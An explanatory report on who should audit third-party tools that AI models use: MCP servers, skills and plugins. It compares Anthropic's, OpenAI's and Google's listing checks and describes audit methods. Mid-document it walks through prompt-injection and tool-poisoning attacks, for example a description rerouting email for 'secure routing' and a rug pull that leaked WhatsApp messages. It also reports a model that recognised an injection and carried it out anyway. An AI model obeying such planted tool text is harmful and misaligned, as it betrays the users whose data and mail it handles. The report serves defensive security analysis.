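# Should AI labs or independent auditors check the third-party tools that AI models use?

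## What the third-party tools are and how an AI model uses them

A large language model produces text. To send an email, search a database or edit a file, it needs a tool, which is either software it can call or written instructions it can load. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example), write some of these tools. Thousands of other companies and individuals write the rest, and a user who connects one of these third-party tools often gives it access to mail, files or company data. One argument about who should check third-party tools is that the labs do not audit them and are not going to, so independent auditors should. The first claim is about present practice, and we can largely settle it using the labs' published policies and outside tests. The second is a prediction, which depends on what auditing would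 cost a lab and what the lab would gain. The conclusion is a recommendation, and it could be wrong even if the labs never audit anything, because audits might catch too little, nobody might pay for them, or users might be safer if tools could do less.

### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared protocol

OpenAI let outside developers extend ChatGPT with plugins in 2023. "Plugin" now means any package of tools, instructions or both that a user adds to an AI product. Labs also call these packages connectors, apps or extensions. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server. The name is a little misleading because many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own laptop.

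MCP spread quickly. In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026 the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main kits at close to half a billion a month. (Automated systems make some unknown share of these downloads, so neither figure is a number of users.)

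Anthropic added skills in late 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. On 17 December 2025 OpenAI opened submissions for an app directory inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), developers submit their MCP connection details, and apps that pass a review can appear in the directory.

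A directory in this sense belongs to a lab, is part of the lab's product and has some form of admission check. A registry is a public catalogue, often open to any publisher. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries, far more than the 10,000 active servers, probably because registries overlap and keep listing abandoned projects. Some registries, such as npm and Smithery, host the files they list. Others, such as mcp.so, mostly link to code on GitHub or a developer's website, so the registry's owner does not control that code.

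In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. The foundation's board decides on money and membership, while the project's maintainers keep control of the technical side. Lab employees still do much of that technical work. In April 2026, Den Delimarsky of Anthropic became one of two lead maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These people govern the protocol itself. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and calls for user consent before any tool runs, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this and leaves it to whoever builds each application.

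### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an AI assistant to handle her email. She finds an email server in a directory or registry and adds it to her host, the application in which she talks to the model. Anthropic's Claude Desktop is a host. So is the code editor Cursor, which another company makes but which may use a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The user decides which server to connect and what access to her mailbox to grant. If the host is a lab's own product, the lab can limit her choices.

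The host then requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name (say, `search_mail` or `send_email`), the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language. The tool's developer writes all of this, and the description can be of any length and contain anything. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven widely used frameworks for building agents and found that every one passes the description unchecked into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers.

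Now the user types that John should know the meeting has moved to Thursday. The host sends the model its standing instructions, the list of tools from every connected server and the conversation so far. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the host turns that choice into a request to the email server. In simplified form:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
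            "arguments": {"to": "john@example.com",
                          "body": "The meeting has moved to Thursday."}}}
```

The lab has the most influence at this point because it trained the model that made the choice, but the user has some too. Li and Gao found that hosts by default show the user the tool and its inputs and ask her to confirm each call, but also offer an auto-run mode that skips this confirmation for some or all tools. The protocol also lets a server pause mid-call and have the host ask the user a question. Earlier versions required a connection that stayed open for this, but the July 2026 version does not. Supabase, a database company whose server keeps no such connection, now wants to use the feature to confirm queries that would delete data. The feature is useful when the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer would leave the question out.

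Once the request arrives, the server acts with the access that the user gave it, and only the developer controls what it does. The server sends the email, but the host and the model cannot see whether it also sends a copy somewhere else, because they receive only the result that it returns. That result enters the model's context like everything else. If the user had asked for a search of her inbox, the result would contain text that strangers wrote, which a model can wrongly treat as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

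### What an outsider can inspect

A local server runs on the user's own computer. Li and Gao give an example configuration, which consists of a command and the options that the host needs to start the program. Because the program is on the user's machine, an outsider can get the same package, take it apart and run it under observation, which helps auditors. But the program can also reach the user's files, which puts the user at risk.

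The configuration for a remote server contains little more than a web address. The code runs on the developer's machines. An outsider can read the tool descriptions, send inputs and look at the results, but can't see the code or what happens to the data. An outsider also can't easily check that the server behaves the same way for everyone. An auditor needs the developer's cooperation to learn more.

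*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) explains why skills are harder to check than they seem, even though anyone with the folder can read the text and scripts in it. A tool performs one operation, such as reading a file, whereas a skill describes a workflow that may use several tools, together with the permissions it needs. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the folder since its author signed it, but not how a model will interpret the instructions. Two harmless skills can also combine into a harmful workflow.

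The categories overlap in practice. A local email server still connects to a mail company's computers, and a script in a skill can call a remote service, so a review that finds no problems in the visible part of a tool may leave much of the tool unchecked.

### Four ways a tool does harm

A vulnerable tool is one whose developer meant no harm but left a mistake that other people can exploit. Typically, the tool passes an input to the computer's command line without checking it first. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test their servers. It accepted unverified inputs, so an attacker could send it a crafted message and run code on the developer's machine. Its maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

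A malicious tool is one built or altered to do harm. Li and Gao describe attackers who publish a server under a name close to a trusted one (`github-mcp` in place of `github`), or who take over an abandoned GitHub account that a registry still links to. Such a server can copy a user's mail without having to fool the model, because the user has given it access.

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description, the text that explains what the tool is for. The model reads them as soon as the user connects the server, so the poisoned tool never has to run. In one example from the research literature, a tool's description contains a rule that all outgoing email must go to a different address for "secure routing". The user asks for an email to John, the model calls the legitimate `send_email` tool from another server, and the message goes to the attacker.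 *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that requiring user approval before a tool runs does not help against a tool that works without running. That is a little too strong for the email example, where a user who read the confirmation box would see the wrong address. But it holds for a user who lets tools run automatically, and probably for one who has already clicked "allow" many times that day.

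The last way is for a developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account, to change a tool after it has passed a check. Security writers call this a rug pull when the change is hostile. The NSA describes a demonstration with WhatsApp in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one. The malicious server had a harmless description at installation but switched to a poisoned one after its second use, and the assistant then gave away the user's WhatsApp messages without asking her. The NSA adds that many hosts do not ask for consent again when an approved server changes. Honest developers update their tools constantly, so banning changes would not be practical, and any check can be out of date the next day.

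### How often tool poisoning works

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers 353 real tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test, the researchers placed one poisoned tool among a server's genuine ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool it called and with what inputs. An attack succeeded if the model used a genuine tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned tool's description. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

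The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 configurations of 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Success rates ranged from 5.1% for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered one input of a legitimate call, as in the email example, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including malicious ones.

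That conclusion no longer holds up well for the strongest models. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran 45 attacks against 18 models. The average success rate was 22.9%, but it varied greatly between models.

| Model | Attack success, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
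| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those from MCPTox because the attacks and the measurement differ. Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools actually run and set up their own server to catch whatever leaked. Their definition of success is still fairly broad. The planted secret demonstrably reached that server in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, though this is partly an artefact of the set-up, because many of the attacker's tools recorded the call without sending anything on. Comparisons within a model family are cleaner. Anthropic's newer models resist far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so resistance doesn't simply increase with scale or time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

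*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tests attacks through tools that web pages offer to a model, and compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Of the five attack conditions that relied on a tool's description, three succeeded less often against the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points, and two showed no change (one of them had never worked). Attacks that exploited the protocol instead of the wording succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against both groups.

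Both MCPTox and the Dynatrace study also used attacks fixed in advance. An attacker who keeps rewriting a tool's description until it works against a specific model would presumably succeed more often. Even a 1% success rate would mean about 10,000 successful attacks if a tool had a million users and each was exposed once.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, resistance to tool poisoning depended mainly on the model. None of the frameworks they tested deliberately inspected tool descriptions, and nine of the twelve configurations scored within three percentage points of one another. So a lab can do a lot about tool poisoning by training its model, without examining any third-party tool. But this training can't stop a server from quietly copying the mail it handles, or fix an exploitable flaw in one. Somebody has to examine those tools or limit what they can reach.

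### Review, scan, audit and certification

People who argue about whether labs check tools often mean different things by "check". In a **review**, a directory's owner checks an app against the owner's own listing policy, which may cover security, privacy terms and whether the app works.

A **scan** is an automated search of a tool for known signs of danger. It uses few enough resources to run on every tool in a registry, but it finds only the signs its author thought to include. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

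An **audit** systematically examines a tool's code, behaviour and operation against stated criteria and reports the result. The criteria and the report matter as much as the examination because they let others see what the auditor looked at and dispute the finding. An independent auditor neither makes the tool nor owns the platform that lists it, but this definition doesn't specify who pays the auditor.

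Under these definitions, a lab that reviews every listing can truthfully say that it checks its tools, even if a critic is right that it doesn't audit them. Product names don't always follow these definitions. For example, the npm registry's `npm audit` command is a scan, because it compares a project's software packages with a list of known vulnerabilities.

**Certification** is a formal statement by an issuing body that something meets a standard, usually based on an audit and valid for a limited period. An ISO 27001 certificate, for instance, covers how an organisation manages information security, so a company can hold one while publishing an MCP server that nobody outside the company has examined.

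## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check before they list a tool

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish detailed instructions for developers who want to list tools in their directories. These instructions are the best public evidence of what the two labs check, although a lab's security staff may do more than it has promised in writing. The dates below matter because the labs often rewrite the instructions, and one of Anthropic's changes in 2026 concerns whether it audits anything.

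### How a server gets into Anthropic's directory

Anthropic calls third-party MCP servers connectors and lists them in one directory for all Claude products. As of 21 November 2026, anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server. The developer pastes the server's web address into a portal, which connects to the server and copies its list of tools. The portal flags any tool that lacks a title or an annotation, a label in which the developer states whether the tool only reads data or can also change or delete it.

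The developer then writes the public listing, explains how users sign in and states who owns the service behind the server. They also confirm that they have run every tool themselves, and they accept seven policy statements, including one about prompt injection. Up to this point, Anthropic has relied almost entirely on what the developer tells it.

After a developer submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". A smaller group of servers also gets a slower review for the label "Verified", in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Developers can't apply for this review. According to its review criteria of 23 November, Anthropic may escalate connectors that it automatically flags as highly useful to Claude users.

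Choosing connectors by usefulness makes some sense for security too, because a flaw in a popular connector exposes more people. But it can miss risky connectors that few people use. One with 200 users might never get a human reviewer, even if it asks for full access to their mailboxes.

Anthropic explained what the labels mean in a version dated 22 November. It has tested a Verified connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met the directory policy at the time. Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit" or a guarantee of how the connector will perform. It screens Community connectors but doesn't review them in depth, and Claude reminds users of this before they connect one. The label mostly informs users and does little to restrict the tools, because once connected, a Community connector's tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's.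 The exceptions are a few extras, such as web pages embedded in the chat, which Anthropic reserves for Verified connectors.

### What Anthropic looks for in a server

Every server in the directory has to meet the same criteria, whatever its label. Many of these criteria concern reliability. A tool must respond successfully to valid input and give useful error messages, and it shouldn't return a whole database when the user wanted a summary.

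Other criteria do affect security. Anthropic rejects a tool that mixes reading and writing, so a developer can't offer one tool that both fetches and deletes records. Claude uses the annotations to decide when to ask for permission. A tool marked as read-only can run without a confirmation each time, while a tool marked as destructive always triggers one. A developer could therefore avoid the confirmation by marking a deleting tool as read-only. A reviewer who ran the tool and then looked at the test account would probably notice, but a scan of only the description and the annotation would miss it. Anthropic doesn't say in the criteria whether its scan covers more than that.

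To prevent tool poisoning, Anthropic's Software Directory Policy (version of 6 August 2026) bans hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions and requires all guidance to the model to be human-readable. It also bans tools that tell Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from an outside source. Without this ban, a developer could submit a harmless description that pointed to a web page, pass the scan, and then put the real instructions on the page. The review criteria also forbid descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools or try to override system instructions. The poisoned description that reroutes all outgoing mail for "secure routing" would break several of these rules.

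Anthropic can enforce rules about descriptions fairly easily because it receives the text. The policy's rules about data are much harder to enforce. For example, a tool must collect only the data it needs and must not log extra parts of the conversation, but Anthropic warns users that it doesn't run third-party servers or control how they handle data. A reviewer who tests `send_email` can see that the message arrives, but not whether the server also kept a copy. Functional tests are good at finding broken tools, but a malicious tool can pass them by doing its advertised job correctly.

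Impersonation is another weak point. Anthropic's policy requires developers to verify that they own or control the domains their software connects to, but as of 23 October, Anthropic did not require technical proof of ownership for its directory. The open MCP Registry did. Under Anthropic's criteria, a server's address should match the service it claims to represent, so a reviewer may still notice a mismatch. But requiring proof of ownership, as OpenAI does, would stop some lookalike servers automatically.

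### When Anthropic began to disclaim a security audit

Anthropic has changed how it describes "Verified" connectors. On 27 June 2026, its *Connector verification* page said that Anthropic had reviewed them "for quality and security". On 12 July, the companion page, *Connectors directory*, described them as "reviewed by Anthropic for security, reliability, and compatibility". By 23 October, *Connectors directory* had replaced that description with the sentence "Verification isn't a security audit". The July wording is therefore out of date as evidence that Anthropic reviews connectors for security.

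This leaves open whether the review itself changed or only its description. "Reviewed for security" was always vague enough to cover a quick look at permissions, so the lawyers may only have clarified the wording. The submission procedure did change, however. On 13 July, Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* still described the aim as a collection of "vetted, and reviewed" servers. Only organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan could submit a remote server, and every submitter had to provide access to a test account, with instructions detailed enough for a reviewer to use the server from end to end. By 21 November, Anthropic had opened submissions to every paid plan and told developers not to put credentials in the portal, because a reviewer would ask for access if the connector went to Verified review.

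The directory seems to have grown too large for the available staff to test. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for the change, and the Community label already existed in June, so some connectors were getting only automated checks before the change.

The directory policy had not changed in the same way by August. The version dated 15 April 2026 in Anthropic's help centre (Anthropic, 2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic reviews submissions for safety, security and compatibility, both initially and on an ongoing basis, and the 6 August version opens with the same statement. This is a broad statement of purpose that covers skills and plugins as well as servers, and it doesn't describe any particular test. The later disclaimer is more specific and deserves more weight in interpreting the Verified label.

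Anthropic has permission to test more deeply. Under its 2025 directory terms, developers authorised Anthropic "to perform security testing on your MCP server". Under the terms that replaced them, in the version of 15 June 2026, Anthropic may test listed software for security vulnerabilities at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it. Developers also agree to cover Anthropic against claims that arise from their tools.

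So Anthropic can run a security test on any listed tool, but it hasn't promised to. The terms also require developers to maintain a way to receive vulnerability reports from Anthropic and third parties, and to investigate those reports with reasonable care. An outside auditor who finds a flaw can therefore report it to the developer, even if the terms don't give auditors permission to look for flaws on the developer's machines.

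### Plugins and skills get a closer look

Anthropic checks plugins much more thoroughly. A Claude plugin is a folder in a GitHub repository, so Anthropic can read the files that users will install. Under the procedure of 1 December 2026, Anthropic checks each version against the directory's rules and runs a security scan on it. A version that fails can't go live, and the developer may see what kind of problem it has, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. For certain other scan findings, a human reviewer must read and approve the version before it goes live.

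By default, a plugin version that passes the security scan goes live only when an Anthropic reviewer publishes it. Until then, the directory keeps offering the last published version. Anthropic can relax this for a plugin so that later versions go live once they pass the scan. If an update to a listed plugin fails the scan, every later version also waits until a reviewer has cleared the plugin.

This deals with change after approval much better than the connector procedure does, because a developer can't alter the listed files without another scan. It doesn't cover everything a plugin may use. If a plugin relies on the developer's remote server, the code on that server isn't in the repository, and the developer submits the server separately as a connector. A plugin can also install other software. In July 2026, in the questions and answers beneath its plugin catalogue, Anthropic warned that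 community plugins may install unverified third-party software that could be malicious. It called its own check at the time a "basic automated review", with a further review of quality and safety for plugins that had an "Anthropic Verified" badge. (The catalogue was not a small one. The plugin for GitHub's official MCP server alone showed 297,738 installs.)

By December, the plugin check was a scan of source files, sometimes followed by a person reading them. It still falls short of an audit. The developer sees the result of each check in the portal, but the procedure doesn't include a report for users on what Anthropic examined and found.

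Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* (version of 5 November 2026) describes another scan, which companies on the Enterprise plan can use for skills and plugins that their own staff upload. Claude reads the files, which usually takes a minute or two, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the upload unless someone at the company with the right permission overrides it. Claude also scans each new version of a skill or plugin.

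This service has several gaps. MCP servers "aren't scanned at this time", and neither are skills and plugins that a company installed before it turned scanning on. (The automatic scan in the connectors directory is a separate process with a different purpose.) The service also isn't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the settings for US health records. These probably include many of the customers with the most sensitive data. Claude looks only for files built to misuse their access, so a skill whose author made an honest mistake can pass, and Anthropic tells customers that a pass isn't a guarantee.

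### How OpenAI reviews a plugin

OpenAI packages third-party tools as plugins, which can contain an MCP connection, skills or both. It lists them in one directory for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* (version of 15 November 2026) describes the submission procedure.

1. The developer verifies their identity, as an individual or a business. OpenAI rejects a plugin published under an unverified name.
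2. The developer uploads the package. Automated checks examine the listing information and any skills, and the skill scan has to finish successfully before the developer can submit.
3. If the plugin uses a remote server, the developer proves control of its domain by placing a code from OpenAI at a set address there. OpenAI then connects to the server and scans the tools it offers.
4. The developer supplies a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin in use and eight test cases. Five are requests that the plugin should carry out. The other three are requests it should not, and OpenAI's examples for a note-taking plugin include a money transfer and the deletion of every note.
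5. The review team approves or rejects the plugin. The developer can appeal a rejection, and decides when to publish after an approval.

OpenAI asks for more up front than Anthropic does for a Community connector. Anthropic also requires every developer to provide a test account, but its reviewers ask for access only if the connector goes to Verified review, and it doesn't require technical proof that the developer controls the domain. The negative test cases are a good idea, since most functional tests only check that a tool does what it should. But the developer writes them, and one with bad intentions is unlikely to include a case that exposes the plugin.

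It is less clear how much of this a person looks at. In the 23 November version of its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI writes that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a user can't infer that a human tested a given plugin. The test accounts and the video suggest that humans test quite a lot of plugins, because an automated scan wouldn't need a video walkthrough.

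OpenAI also publishes the common reasons for rejection: reviewers couldn't connect to the server or sign in, a test case produced the wrong result, the tool returned personal data that the developer's privacy policy didn't mention, or the tool's annotations didn't match its behaviour. Security flaws in the server's code aren't on the list. That may only mean that reviewers rarely find them, but it would also make sense if reviewers test the tool from outside, as a user would.

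OpenAI's written rules resemble Anthropic's. Its *Plugin guidelines*, in the version of 7 November, prohibit developers from using descriptions to seek secrets, direct unauthorised transfers of data, override safeguards or conceal behaviour, even if the text is encoded. OpenAI also requires a separate tool for each operation that the model can call. This rules out a general-purpose tool that could look up further operations after the review, because reviewers would never have seen them. OpenAI won't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial go-betweens for another company's service. An unofficial mail plugin, for example, would put a stranger's server between the user and her mailbox, and the rule removes that risk without anyone having to examine the server.

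### What OpenAI checks again after approval

OpenAI keeps checking plugins after they go live, which it calls "continuous review". When it scans a server, it stores each tool's definition, including the name, description, inputs and annotations. It then rescans the server every day and compares the current tools with the stored definitions.

OpenAI treats each tool in a plugin separately, so a problem with one doesn't hold up the others. If the developer of an email plugin removes `search_mail`, adds `delete_mail` and rewrites the description of `send_email`, `search_mail` disappears as soon as the next scan runs. `delete_mail` stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and `send_email` keeps working with its old description until the new one passes. A check that fails to finish doesn't count as a pass.

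Continuous review should help against some rug pulls. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA described, a server switched to a poisoned description after its second use. Under continuous review, the model would keep using the stored description unless the poisoned one passed the automated checks. OpenAI's instructions to developers don't include a detection rate, so they don't show how well those checks work. Anthropic tells connector users that a developer can change tools at any time and advises them to watch for unexpected behaviour.

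This process doesn't cover the code behind the tools. OpenAI tells developers that it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and every tool call goes to the live server. Changes on the server therefore take effect before any scan can detect them. Developers can change the code or the results a tool returns without submitting a new version, as long as the published definition is still accurate.

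Suppose the same developer adds one line of code that forwards a copy of each message to another address. The name, description and inputs of `send_email` stay the same, so the next day's comparison finds no difference. A developer could also start putting instructions for the model in the results a search tool returns, and the comparison would miss this too because the stored definition would not change. OpenAI investigates user reports and can remove a plugin at any time, but someone has to notice the problem first.

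Scanning the descriptions more often wouldn't close this gap, because a remote server's code stays with its developer. A developer who wants to move the server to a different host has to create a new plugin and repeat the whole review, which helps a little.

### Tools that no lab has listed

Directory checks protect only people who use the directory. Anyone who has a connector's web address can add it to Claude, even if the directory doesn't list it. Such a connector gets the label "Custom", and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it.

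OpenAI takes a similar position on custom apps, which organisations connect to ChatGPT themselves through MCP. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) states that the company "does not vet or certify" them. OpenAI does screen the text that the app's server supplies, block known malicious domains, monitor tool calls and ask the user to confirm actions that change data. In a business workspace, only an owner or administrator can add a custom app, and an administrator must approve new or altered tools before anyone can use them. OpenAI advises organisations to connect a custom server only if they know and trust it.

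The whitepaper also leaves much of the checking of plugins and outside skills to the customer. For plugins that include servers or automatic scripts, OpenAI recommends reviewing the commands they start, the credentials they need, the network addresses they contact and the events that trigger the scripts. These checks are a sensible starting point for an audit brief, but few small businesses have anyone who could carry them out.

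There is less evidence on Google, and it is older. Gemini CLI is Google's AI assistant for the command line, and developers can extend it with tools from a public gallery. On 8 October 2025, Google's *Browse Extensions* listed 76 extensions, some of them for well-known services such as Stripe and MongoDB. In a notice above the list, Google said that it "does not vet, endorse, or guarantee" their functionality or security, and asked users to inspect the source code before installing them. The extensions came from public repositories, so an outside auditor could at least have read the code published there without Google's help. Google may have changed its practice since, and a notice on one gallery for programmers doesn't show what Google checks for the Gemini app or its products for companies. But it does show that a frontier lab has listed third-party tools without vetting them.

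### The procedures compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both scan what developers submit, have rules against hidden instructions, and have people test some of the tools. But in these documents, neither they nor Google promise a security audit of each listed tool. Anthropic explicitly says that a connector's Verified status does not guarantee one. Its plugin procedure comes closest, with a security scan of the source files in every version, but a person reads only some of them.

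| Route | Who is checked | What is tested | Is code read? | What happens on change | What is disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Community connector | Company details from the developer; no proof of domain | Automatic scan for policy compliance | No reading of server code described | Developer can change tools at any time | No in-depth review |
| Anthropic, Verified connector | As above | Functional test of each tool | No reading of server code described | Developer can change tools after review | Not a security audit or a guarantee |
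| Anthropic, plugin | GitHub account with write access to the repository | Directory rules and a security scan | Yes, by a scanner; by a person for some versions | New scan before a new version goes live | Limits to what Anthropic can review (July 2026) |
| OpenAI, listed plugin | Verified person or business; proof of domain | Tool definitions, skills and developer's test cases | Skills scanned; no copy of server code kept | Changed definitions wait for checks; server code changes at once | No promise that a person reviews each plugin |
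| OpenAI, custom app | Left to the customer | Screening of supplied text and tool calls | No | Administrator approves new or altered tools | OpenAI does not vet or certify |
| Google, Gemini CLI extension (October 2025) | No check described | No vetting by Google | Left to the user | No check described | No vetting, endorsement or guarantee |

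## How a tool is audited and how far the result can be trusted

An audit goes further than the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, but most of its steps are familiar from ordinary software security. To audit the email server with its `search_mail` and `send_email` tools, an auditor chooses a version, reads its code, traces the other software it depends on and runs it somewhere safe. The auditor then confirms anything suspicious by hand, tells the developer, publishes a report and checks the tool again when it changes. Software can do much of the reading and running. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often such software is right, and in some of their tests about half of its alerts were wrong.

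### Fixing the version and the scope

An audit result applies to particular files, so the auditor has to record exactly which ones. A version number is a weak record because it is only a label the developer chose. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents, is better because changing a single character in the file produces a different hash.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *After the Party*, when they tested the scanners of ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They wanted to judge only skills whose exact files they had, so they started with 61,990 listings from June and kept those whose version number matched their archive and whose files all matched in size and hash. Only 276 were left. The archive ended in March, so many of the excluded skills were newer. But nearly half of the June listings already existed in March,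 so many older skills must have changed or been hard to match.

A remote server may run code that differs from its public code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) mentions version mismatches, wrappers around the program and the operator's own settings as causes.

The auditor also has to write down what the tool is for, because the same behaviour can be fine in one tool and alarming in another. An email server, for example, has to send data to other people. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector raised a data exfiltration warning on 996 skills classed as suspicious by the ClawHub registry and on 1,196 classed as clean. Many of the clean ones presumably did what they advertised, such as summarising a user's email and posting the summary to a channel she had chosen. Writing down the tool's purpose takes little time, but an auditor who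 skips this step will often report intended behaviour as a flaw.

### Reading the descriptions and the code

Tool descriptions are the quickest part to read. A person could read the email server's in a few minutes and would probably notice an instruction to reroute all outgoing mail. But the descriptions reveal very little about what the code does. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test on 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The scanner may well have improved since that test in September 2025, but a scanner that reads only descriptions would still miss most of those attacks.

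Reading a tool's code can reveal flaws such as command injection, where an attacker's input is run as a command. Scanners search for these flaws with patterns, and some patterns work much better than others. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a scanner with 31 patterns on the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, and one person checked 294 of its alerts by hand. The scanner's precision, the share of its alerts that proved correct, was 56% overall. It was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, which a scanner can recognise from a single line, but only 17% for command injection. A pattern can find a line that runs a command, but whether an attacker can control that command depends on code elsewhere in the program.

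The same person checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. That is a good result, but it covers only the eight kinds of problem the scanner was built to find. A malicious author can also disguise a skill to get it past scanners that only read its files. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for all eight scanners it tested.

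Automated reading is fast. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a scanner made by Cisco took about 21 seconds per skill. Human reading is much slower, but it's hard to avoid when auditors need to check whether the code matches the tool's stated purpose.

### Tracing dependencies

The email server may consist of 300 lines of code that load fifty packages written by other people. An auditor lists those packages and any others that they load, then runs a scan such as `npm audit` on them. The scan takes seconds, but it finds only flaws that somebody has already reported, so it misses new flaws and malicious packages that nobody has noticed yet.

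The auditor also checks whether the developer pinned each package to a specific version. If the email server asks for the latest version of a package, a user who installs it next week may get code that the auditor never saw, even though the server's own files haven't changed. Skills can have the same problem, but it is harder to spot because the instruction for the agent to download a program before it starts can be a line of ordinary text. A command that reads only package lists will miss that line, so somebody has to read the instructions and follow every link.

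### Running the tool in isolation

Some behaviour only becomes visible when the tool runs, so auditors run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything valuable. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, used a sandbox to confirm that its generated samples really did something harmful, and an auditor could use much the same set-up:

1. Install the skill in a sealed container together with an agent.
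2. Give the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose.
3. Record every network connection, file access and program start, including those of any programs that the skill itself starts.
4. Compare the record with the behaviour expected of an attack, first with fixed rules and then with a language model.

To audit a local email server, the auditor would set up a test mailbox, ask the agent to send John a message, and record the server's connections. A connection to the mail company is normal. If the server also connects to an unrelated address, the auditor has found a connection that the server's description would not have revealed.

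Many harmless tools read private files and also use the internet, so a connection alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Ji and colleagues' system, SkillDetonate, therefore marks sensitive data and tracks where it goes. When the researchers switched off this tracking, false alarms on harmless skills rose from 2% to 16%, while the detection rate barely changed.

A sandbox run can only reveal what happens during the run. Most of the malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained an instruction that the agent read but didn't follow, so there was nothing to record. A model that resists malicious instructions well is therefore less useful for this kind of test, even though it is safer for users. An auditor could use a more obedient model, and Ji and colleagues suggest training one for the purpose. SkillDetonate missed other skills because they needed an account or an API key that the researchers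 hadn't set up, or tried to contact a server that no longer existed. A malicious tool may also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it is. An instruction that only changes what the agent writes, such as one to recommend a certain product, leaves no trace in files or network traffic, so someone has to judge the agent's answers too.

Computing time is not much of an obstacle to auditing. SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds per skill. At that speed, the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset would take 119 days on one computer, or a little over a day on a hundred. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looks for flaws in servers and then tries to exploit them, took about 15 minutes per server on a random sample of 500 and finished 90% of them within half an hour.

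Getting the tools to run is harder. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built a system of AI agents to install servers from public code and repair whatever failed. Their collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 distinct servers, and they report that just over 37,000 can be tested while running.

### Confirming findings by hand

Somebody then has to work out which alerts are real, and many may not be. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a sweep by the security company Trend Micro in which an agent based on Google's Gemini read the code of about 19,000 open-source MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. When the researchers asked the same model to look again more critically, just over 15,000 remained. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to a second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers reviewed those 438 by hand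 and confirmed 93 as exploitable, which is 21% of the cases they reviewed and about 4% of the sample.

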